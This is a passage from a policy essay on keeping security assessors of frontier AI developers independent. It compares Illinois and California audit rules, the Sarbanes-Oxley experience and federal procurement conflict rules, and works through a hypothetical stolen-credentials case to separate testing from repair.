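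The shortage is less serious for the audits Illinois requires. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the Act doesn't require a test against a state-level attacker. A large accounting or security firm could probably qualify by hiring a few AI specialists. Illinois could therefore adopt a ban and still have enough auditors, though some of them might be unable to tell whether an intelligence service could steal the weights.

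### Six developers and eight firms

The effect of a ban depends on how developers' existing contracts are spread among the capable firms. To use invented numbers, suppose there are six developers and eight firms that can imitate a state-level attacker, and each developer already uses three of the eight for advisory work or remediation.

| Rule | Firms each developer can choose from |
|---|---|
| No ban | 8 |
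| Client-specific ban on current advisers | 5 |
| The same ban with a three-year look-back period, if the developer kept the same three advisers | 5 |
| The same, if it replaced one adviser each year | 3 |
| The same, if it replaced two advisers each year | 1 |
| Sector-wide separation, if every firm advises at least one developer | 0 at first |
| Sector-wide separation, after three firms give up advisory work and remediation | 3 |

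Whether five eligible firms are enough depends on how much work each can take on. If all six developers use the same three firms for advice, the same five firms are left to assess all of them. If each of the five can do only one thorough test a year, one developer would not be tested that year. This overlap is quite likely, since developers will tend to want advice from the firms with the best reputations.

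The look-back period penalises developers that often change advisers. A developer that replaces one adviser each year uses five firms over three years, which leaves three that could assess it. This is perverse, because bringing in new advisers is a good way to find flaws the old ones missed. Barring a firm only while the developer uses its design would be fairer to such a developer, but could disqualify the firm for much longer than three years.

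Under sector-wide separation, the result depends on whether each firm chooses to advise or to assess. The six developers have 18 advisory relationships with the eight firms, an average of 2.25 per firm. If three firms become pure assessors, the other five must handle an average of 3.6 each, which is 60% more. Developers would then have fewer good people to build their defences as well as fewer to test them. If a look-back period covered work for any developer, the three new assessors would also have to wait three years before assessing anybody.

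### Hiring an assessor to disqualify it

A client-specific ban also lets a developer disqualify an assessor it fears. If one of the five eligible firms is known for harsh reports, the developer can disqualify it by giving it a small design contract. If the developer does the same with three more firms, only one remains, and the developer has in effect chosen its own assessor while obeying the ban. People in divorces sometimes use a similar tactic, consulting all the best local lawyers so that none of them can represent the other spouse.

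An assessor can turn the contract down, so a developer using this tactic would have to pay enough to make accepting it worthwhile. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning a $1 million assessment should want at least $200,000 to give up that chance, or about $600,000 if the look-back period would exclude it for three years. Many developers could easily afford this, and they would also get some useful advice.

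Sector-wide separation makes the tactic far more expensive. If three assessors evenly split six assessments a year at $1 million each, each firm earns $2 million a year, all of which it would lose by accepting one developer's contract. A simpler solution is to keep the client-specific ban but make each developer responsible for ensuring that enough firms remain eligible to assess it. For example, a regulator could require at least four eligible firms at all times and refuse to relax the ban for a developer whose own contracts caused the shortage.

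### What happened to large companies after Sarbanes-Oxley

Large companies faced a similar problem in 2003, when the new independence rules took effect just after Andersen's collapse had left only four big accounting firms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress, asked these companies about it twice.

GAO's *Accounting Firm Consolidation* (2003) reports that all 159 Fortune 1000 companies in its sample used a big four firm. Of these companies, 88% would not consider a firm outside the big four, mostly because they wanted technical skill, knowledge of their industry, a strong reputation and enough staff. The bans reduced their options further. One company used a second big firm for internal audit and a third for tax, so it had only one easy alternative to its current auditor. A utility thought only one other big firm understood its industry.

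Five years after Sarbanes-Oxley, large companies were less satisfied with their choice of auditors. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that 57% considered their choice inadequate, up from 43% in an earlier survey, and 82% saw themselves as limited to three or fewer firms. Almost all the large companies (96%) bought some non-audit services from one of the big four, which could rule that firm out as their next auditor.

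Yet the audit market kept working. Fees rose sharply, but GAO's statistical model suggested the rise was due to factors other than concentration, and companies generally thought audits had improved. Among large companies that had kept the same auditor since 2003, 27% said the independence rules played some part in the decision, but only 9% called them very important. A few companies kept at least one of the big four free of barred work so that they could switch to it. GAO saw no need for immediate action but warned that losing another big firm would further reduce companies' choices and might raise fees.

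This is good evidence that a ban can survive in a market with only four main suppliers. But each of those suppliers had thousands of partners, tens of thousands of employees and more than a thousand listed clients, so when a ban stopped one from auditing a company, the other three could find the staff. If a ban excluded a specialist AI firm with 20 people, the other firms might already be fully booked.

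The accounting market also suggests that new firms may not fill a shortage of assessors for the most demanding work. Smaller accounting firms took over the audits of many of the smallest listed companies, and the big four's share of that group fell from 44% to 22% between 2002 and 2006, while their share of the largest companies stayed at 98%. More than 70% of the smaller firms were not trying to win large clients, and the most common obstacle to growth was finding staff. AI security could easily develop the same way, with new firms competing for routine certificates and leaving the hardest tests to the few that already do them.

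### Ways to ease a shortage

Phasing in the ban would help most with existing contracts. The SEC did this in 2003, when it gave accounting firms a year to finish barred work already under contract. A government could first bar new contracts between a developer and its assessor, then add the look-back period two or three years later. It would also need to consider developers that have just grown large enough for the law to apply. In Illinois, a developer that first qualifies after the start of 2028 has 90 days before it must hire an auditor, according to Levi and colleagues. If Illinois added a three-year look-back period, such a developer might have disqualified most of the good firms before the law applied to it.

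Waivers can deal with cases that the drafters of a ban didn't foresee, but in a small field almost every developer could claim to be such a case. The developer should have to persuade an official that it needs a waiver before the assessment begins, as under the EU's rules for testing financial companies. The official should publish which firms were ineligible, which ones declined the work and why. Critics could then notice if the same developer needed a waiver every year, and governments could see where the shortage was worst, which nobody can currently say with much confidence.

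Several firms can also form a consortium. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms could join with specialists, with a lead assessor taking responsibility for the whole report. This would make good use of small firms and academics who could not manage a full assessment alone. However, it does little for the scarcest skill. If only 40 people can find a route that nobody has tried before, forming consortia does not increase that number. Each firm may also more easily assume that another one checked the backup system. The ban would have to cover every member of the consortium, or a developer's adviser could return as a subcontractor.

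Governments could lend their own experts to private assessors for a few weeks at a time. These experts may know better than anyone how intelligence services work, and their employer sells nothing to the developer. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and concluded that public bodies might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a market as large as the United States or the European Union. It would still leave most security audits to private firms under public supervision, because such audits are well established elsewhere.

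That seems right for ordinary corporate security but less so for protecting weights from a foreign government. In Stein's own case study of cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, where the information is highly sensitive, public bodies help collect the evidence and also judge it. Lending three people to a private team is much cheaper than building an agency, but intelligence agencies may not want to spare them. Some of the people lent may also hope for a job at the developer afterwards, so they would need a cooling-off period too.

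The last remedy is to exempt individual specialists for a limited time. Suppose only a dozen people can test one kind of sealed hardware, and most have already advised a developer on it. A ban could still let one of them test parts that somebody else designed, with a lead assessor who has no conflict signing the report. The exception should expire after perhaps two years unless the regulator finds that the shortage continues, because firms that benefit from it will otherwise have little reason to train anyone else. This is a much smaller concession than exempting a whole firm, and it is probably the best answer to the claim that the field is too small.

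AI may also ease the shortage of assessors. This year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so software can do some of an attacker's work. A team of ten with good agents might test as much as a far larger team could a few years ago. But the best agents come from the developers being assessed, and an assessor that relied on a developer's model to attack that developer would have a new kind of dependence to disclose.

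### Whether the Illinois audits will attract new firms

The yearly audits due to begin in Illinois in January 2028 give firms a reason to prepare. Brundage and colleagues note that demand for product testing eventually produced plenty of qualified laboratories, but that a few large organisations dominate that industry because they can spread the cost of equipment and accreditation over many kinds of product. The most likely new AI auditors are therefore big accounting and security firms, which often also sell consulting and would lose the most from a ban.

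The guaranteed market is small because the Act covers only the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If six developers each paid $1 million, and a skilled tester cost a firm $300,000 a year, the market would support 20 testers. Continuous audits at the highest levels might each cost several million dollars a year, but Illinois doesn't require them.

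January 2028 is also only about 13 months away. That may be long enough to teach an experienced penetration tester how developers store weights, but it is probably too short to train a beginner. Developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more. Brundage and colleagues add that assessors may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits that their fees could not cover.

Other states may add to the demand, though mostly later. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how to license AI auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped to shape the Illinois and California laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. It thinks the state could attract new auditing firms because of the technology industry around Washington. That area also has many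 former intelligence staff, who would be especially useful for testing the security of model weights. California's standards and register may not be ready until after the first Illinois audits.

Illinois will probably have enough firms by 2028 to check whether developers follow their own frameworks, even with a client-specific ban. It is much less likely to attract new firms that can simulate an attack by a nation-state, because the Act doesn't require that test and developers have little reason to pay for it. A law that required the test and announced the date several years ahead would give firms a better reason to hire and train people to do it.

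## Where testing ends and repair begins

A rule that lets assessors test a developer's defences but not repair them has to define where testing stops. This line is easier to draw in financial auditing. If an auditor finds that a client has counted $3 million of sales a year too early, any competent bookkeeper would correct the error by moving the $3 million into the following year. The auditor can give the right number without designing anything, and can check the correction by arithmetic.

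A security finding rarely determines the repair in this way. A developer can usually close a hole by several methods, some of which open other holes, and the best way to find out whether a repair works is to attack it. Testers can't always save their findings for the final report either, because a foreign intelligence service could use a route to the weights before the report is finished. Testers may even have to make small repairs themselves. For example, a tester who creates a hidden account to prove it can be done has to delete it before leaving, which changes the developer's system.

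### From the first report to the retest

In a hypothetical case, a tester tricks an engineer into typing a password and login code into a fake page. The stolen credentials give the tester access to an old program that copies finished models between data centres and can read the store of model weights. The engineer has not worked on the copying project for two years.

The assessor could do up to seven things about this. The table lists them from least to most involved, except for the retest, which comes last because it can only follow a repair.

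| Act | What the assessor does | Would it later be judging its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Report the weakness | Tells the developer that these credentials can read the weights | No |
| Explain the cause | Points out that the program still trusts an old list of engineers | Barely, though it may have picked the wrong cause |
| Recommend a type of fix | Suggests that a second person approve every request to read the weights | A little, because it will test an idea that it favoured |
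| Choose the design | Decides who may approve, on which devices, and what happens at night | Yes |
| Build it | Writes and installs the approval software | Yes, including its own coding errors |
| Run it | Watches the approvals and reacts to suspicious ones | Yes, every day |
| Retest it | Steals new credentials and attacks again | Only if it chose the design, built it or runs it |

Even an explanation can create a small self-review threat. If the assessor blames the old list, the developer will delete the out-of-date names. But the program may also fail to check which computer a request comes from, so a spy who steals a current engineer's credentials could still get in. An assessor who was sure the list was the cause may not look hard for this second flaw. The retest should therefore use a different engineer's credentials, which would also show whether the developer had only locked out the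 first engineer.

The biggest change comes when an assessor goes from recommending a type of fix to choosing its design. Recommending that a second person approve every request for the model's weights leaves the difficult decisions to the developer. The chips that run the model need the weights all the time, so the developer must decide which requests go through automatically. It must also decide how to handle requests at night, when the second person is asleep. If the design lets one engineer on night duty approve requests alone, an intruder needs only that engineer's credentials to get a request approved at night. Next year's assessor should look closely at this exception, but an assessor who wrote it has already decided that it is safe.

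A recommendation can be so detailed that it amounts to a design. One test is whether the developer's staff still have real decisions to make after reading it, which they don't if it specifies the product, the settings and the approvers.

To stay independent while advising audit clients, accountants rely on the client's freedom to refuse the advice. Selcer (2020), in *The case of the matter for Ann Tymatter*, imagines an accountant whose audit client asks which of its security policies are unclear, whether its procedures are adequate and where it could add controls. Selcer concludes that the accountant stays independent because the client can reject her recommendations. That seems right for someone who audits the client's accounts rather than its security controls. But someone assessing the security of model weights has to certify the controls they suggested, so the client's freedom to refuse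 is less reassuring.

### What existing texts say about recommendations

Auditors in Illinois have to give only limited advice. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May to replace the whole bill, requires the audit report to include, "if applicable", any material deviations from the law's requirements and "any recommendations" for improving the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". An auditor with nothing to recommend can leave recommendations out. Any recommendations concern how the developer keeps its promises, and the auditor doesn't have to say whether those promises are good enough.

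If the developer promises in its published framework that only people on current projects can read the weights, the stolen credentials reveal a deviation, and the auditor might recommend a monthly review of the access list. If the developer promises only "appropriate access controls", the auditor might find no deviation and recommend nothing. The same auditor may return the next year and judge whether the monthly review it recommended worked. Illinois therefore accepts a little self-review in exchange for useful reports, which is probably reasonable.

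California at first took a much stricter view of recommendations. Its privacy law requires businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant security risk to have their cybersecurity audited every year. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft* (2023) of the rules for these audits barred auditors from taking part in business activities that they might assess in the current or a later audit. Its examples were developing procedures, preparing the business's documents, implementing or maintaining its cybersecurity programme, and making recommendations about that programme. Read literally, this would have let an auditor report that stolen credentials reached the store but not suggest a second approver. Yet the same draft required auditors to identify every gap and to follow up on gaps from earlier audits.

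The California Privacy Protection Agency removed this problem in 2025 by adding a few words. The adopted rule, as quoted in IAPP's *Internal versus external auditor*, forbids "making recommendations regarding the business's cybersecurity program (separate from articulating audit findings)". The agency's *Explanation of Modified Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025) confirms that an auditor may make recommendations as part of its findings. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency argues that such recommendations help a business improve its security without compromising the auditor's independence.

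The draft had also barred activities that might "appear to compromise" an auditor's independence, much as the SEC expects accountants to appear independent as well as be independent. The agency deleted these words to make the rule clearer and easier to follow, which loosened the rule further. A California auditor therefore has to avoid activities that may compromise its independence, but not those that only appear to.

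In the invented case, the adopted rule would let the auditor suggest a second approver in its report, but not write a separate paper three months later comparing approval systems. The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on where the advice appears, not on how detailed it is. A firm could put a complete design into a 40-page "finding" and argue that it had followed the rule.

California's rule has an advantage over a fixed look-back period because it depends on whether the auditor may assess the activity later. A firm that built the approval software would apparently stay disqualified for as long as the software fell within the audit. The SEC similarly makes an exception for work whose results the auditors won't test. California also applies its rule to a business's own employees, who may serve as auditors if they report to an executive who doesn't run the business's cybersecurity.

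California's regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's page on the rulemaking, but businesses will phase in the audits between 2027 and 2030, so it is too early to know how auditors will interpret the regulations. They cover only personal information. A developer with a popular chatbot probably holds enough of it to need an audit. If so, a firm that designed the protection for users' conversations could not audit that protection, but the rule would not stop the firm from both designing and assessing the storage for the developer's model weights.

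Government auditors see recommendations as a normal part of the job. GAO, which published a guide to cybersecurity audits in 2023, says such audits are essential for identifying weaknesses and developing recommendations, and it has made thousands of recommendations itself. But GAO doesn't sell repairs, so it can't win a contract by recommending them.

Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, but some of their other proposals would bring auditors close to consulting. They want audit reports to include recommendations as standard, and they want continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as system settings that drift from their intended values. In the invented case, such a monitor could raise an alarm if the copying program regained access to the weights a month after the repair. That would be very useful, but if the developer's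 staff came to rely on the alarm, the auditor would be running part of the defences it audits. One solution is to require the developer to have its own alarm and to use the auditor's only to check whether the developer noticed the problem in time.

Brundage and colleagues also cite financial auditors and penetration testers as outsiders with whom companies already share sensitive information. The two professions treat repairs very differently. Penetration testers often report a flaw, wait for the client to fix it and attack again, sometimes for several rounds. Such retesting is compatible with a strict boundary between testing and repair as long as the client's staff or another company makes the changes.

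A developer could also get this kind of continuous help from an internal audit team that reports to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes the protection of model weights among the things such a team could cover. The team could consist of employees, outside specialists or a mixture. Teams that are at least partly in-house expose fewer secrets but raise more doubts about independence than fully outsourced ones. If an outside firm supplied the specialists, it should not also sign the certificate that insurers rely on, because it would be relying partly on its own checks, as Andersen did at Enron.

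### Exercises, emergencies, tools and standards

Joint exercises with the defenders make it hard to tell who did what. The tester uses the stolen credentials again while the developer's security staff watch. The tester points out that an alarm would have gone off if it had covered the copying program, a defender changes the alarm, and they try again. After an afternoon, nobody may remember who suggested the final setting. California's rule doesn't clearly say how much of this an auditor may do. IAPP asks whether an internal auditor could even attend a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined attack, and finds no clear answer.

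Banning joint exercises would remove one of the best ways for assessors to share what they know with defenders. A better rule would let assessors take part but require the defenders to make every change themselves, with a written record of who suggested what. At the next assessment, someone who did not take part in the exercise should test those changes.

Emergencies are harder because there may be no time to hire another firm. Suppose the assessor discovers during a test that a real intruder is using the same route as the test. It would be absurd to make the assessor stand by while the intruder steals the model weights. The assessor should be free to lock accounts, disconnect machines and preserve evidence until another firm can take over. Afterwards, it should not assess the changes it made or how well the developer handled the emergency.

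A firm that certified the defences can help to stop the theft, but somebody else should investigate how the intruder got in. A firm that certified the weight store six months earlier has a strong reason to conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the intruder used a new method that nobody could have foreseen.

A tool used in a test can become part of the developer's defences. The assessor in this case may have found the copying program with its own scanner, and the developer may want to license the scanner and run it every night. Besides the conflict that comes with selling any product to a client, this would give the defences and the assessor's tests the same blind spot. If the scanner misses a certain kind of account, both the nightly scan and the assessor's next test will miss it, and the second clean result will seem to confirm the first. It would be safer for the assessor to provide a small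 script that checks only for this flaw, at no extra charge, and to use other methods in the next assessment.

An assessor can also influence its conclusion before testing starts by helping to write the standard. This matters especially in Illinois, where the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. Suppose that a firm drafts the framework's section on weight security and requires two people to approve every *export* of the weights to an outside system. An intruder with the stolen credentials could still *read* the weights through the copying program without triggering that rule. If the firm later audits the developer, it can truthfully report that the developer followed its framework. California's ban on developing procedures and preparing documents would probably stop a firm from doing both jobs, but the Illinois Act, on the narrow reading, would not.

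Helping to write a public standard is less worrying, because other experts can object to a requirement that suits one firm's methods. It may also be unavoidable. If only a few firms understand how intelligence services attack AI developers, a standard written without them would probably be poor.

### Conflicts in federal procurement

The rules for American government contractors offer an alternative to a list of banned services. They address how one contract could distort another. GAO, which hears complaints from losing bidders, sorts these conflicts of interest into three categories.

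| Category | Typical example in government | Example in the stolen-credentials case |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired objectivity | A contractor evaluates its own products | The firm that built the approval software tests it |
| Biased ground rules | A contractor writes the specification for a contract and then bids for it | The firm that drafted the framework audits compliance with it |
| Unequal access to information | A contractor uses confidential information from one contract to win another | The firm that found the route to the weights uses this knowledge to win the repair contract |

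These categories cover some conflicts that the accountants' list misses. An assessor that licenses its scanner to the developer has impaired objectivity, even though it didn't design anything specially for that client. Drafting the framework clearly belongs under biased ground rules. Unequal access also covers an assessor that uses one developer's secrets to advise another, which a client-specific ban doesn't prevent.

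A developer may not mind unequal access for repairs, since a firm that already knows the flaw can probably fix it for less money. But this advantage makes the tester the most likely winner of the repair contract, which would make it more dependent on the developer's fees.

Under the federal approach, a wall between teams can address unequal access to information because it keeps confidential findings from the people who prepare the bid. But GAO has given such walls little weight as a remedy for impaired objectivity, which supports the critics' argument that two teams in one firm still share the profits.

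The categories are less predictable than a list, however, and somebody has to apply them. In procurement, a government official examines the conflict and can refuse to award the contract. That official is buying the evaluation and usually wants it to be honest. A developer buying an assessment of itself may want a lenient one, so a regulator would have to do the official's job. Losing bidders also help police federal contracts by complaining. Rival assessors could do the same in AI, but the field is small, and they may not want to offend a developer that could hire them next year.

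### Three rules tried on the stolen credentials

Lawmakers could write the boundary into a rule by following California's approach, following the approach used in federal procurement, or limiting assessors to describing what a repair must achieve.

- **California version:** "An assessor may not take part in any activity that it may later assess, except by stating its findings and related recommendations."
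- **Procurement version:** "A firm may not assess a developer if its other work could bias its judgement or if it helped to write the standard. It may not use what it learns in an assessment to win other work. The regulator may grant exceptions in advance."
- **Outcome version:** "An assessor may state what is wrong, why, and what a repair must achieve. The developer must choose the repair, and somebody else must build and run it. In an emergency the assessor may contain an intrusion for up to 72 hours, but another firm must assess whatever it changed."

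The table shows whether a firm could do each thing and still assess the weight store the following year.

| Act | California version | Procurement version | Outcome version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a second approver | Yes, within a finding | Probably | No, but it may say that one stolen account must not be enough |
| Choose the approvers and the software | Unclear, if it does so within a finding | No | No |
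| Retest a repair by another company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock out a real intruder | Probably not | Perhaps only with permission, which may come too late | Yes, except for the parts it changed |
| License its scanner to the developer | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Draft the developer's framework | No | No | Yes |

The outcome version most clearly marks the step from recommending to designing, where most of the self-review threat begins. If the requirement is "One stolen account must not be enough to read the weights", the developer knows that locking out a single engineer won't meet it, and the assessor has something definite to retest. The developer can still choose a second approver, sealed hardware or any other method that works.

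The main drawback is that an assessor who knows a cheap and reliable fix can't mention it, and the developer may spend weeks on a worse one. One compromise would let the assessor name at least two acceptable fixes, so the developer still has to choose. If only one fix could work, the assessor might as well name it, because there is no design choice to defend later.

The outcome version also lets an assessor license its scanner to the developer and draft the framework. One more sentence could prohibit both: "An assessor may not sell security products to the developer or draft the framework that it will assess." Even with that sentence, the rule would do little about fee dependence, because the firm could hope to give up the assessment next year and build the repairs instead.
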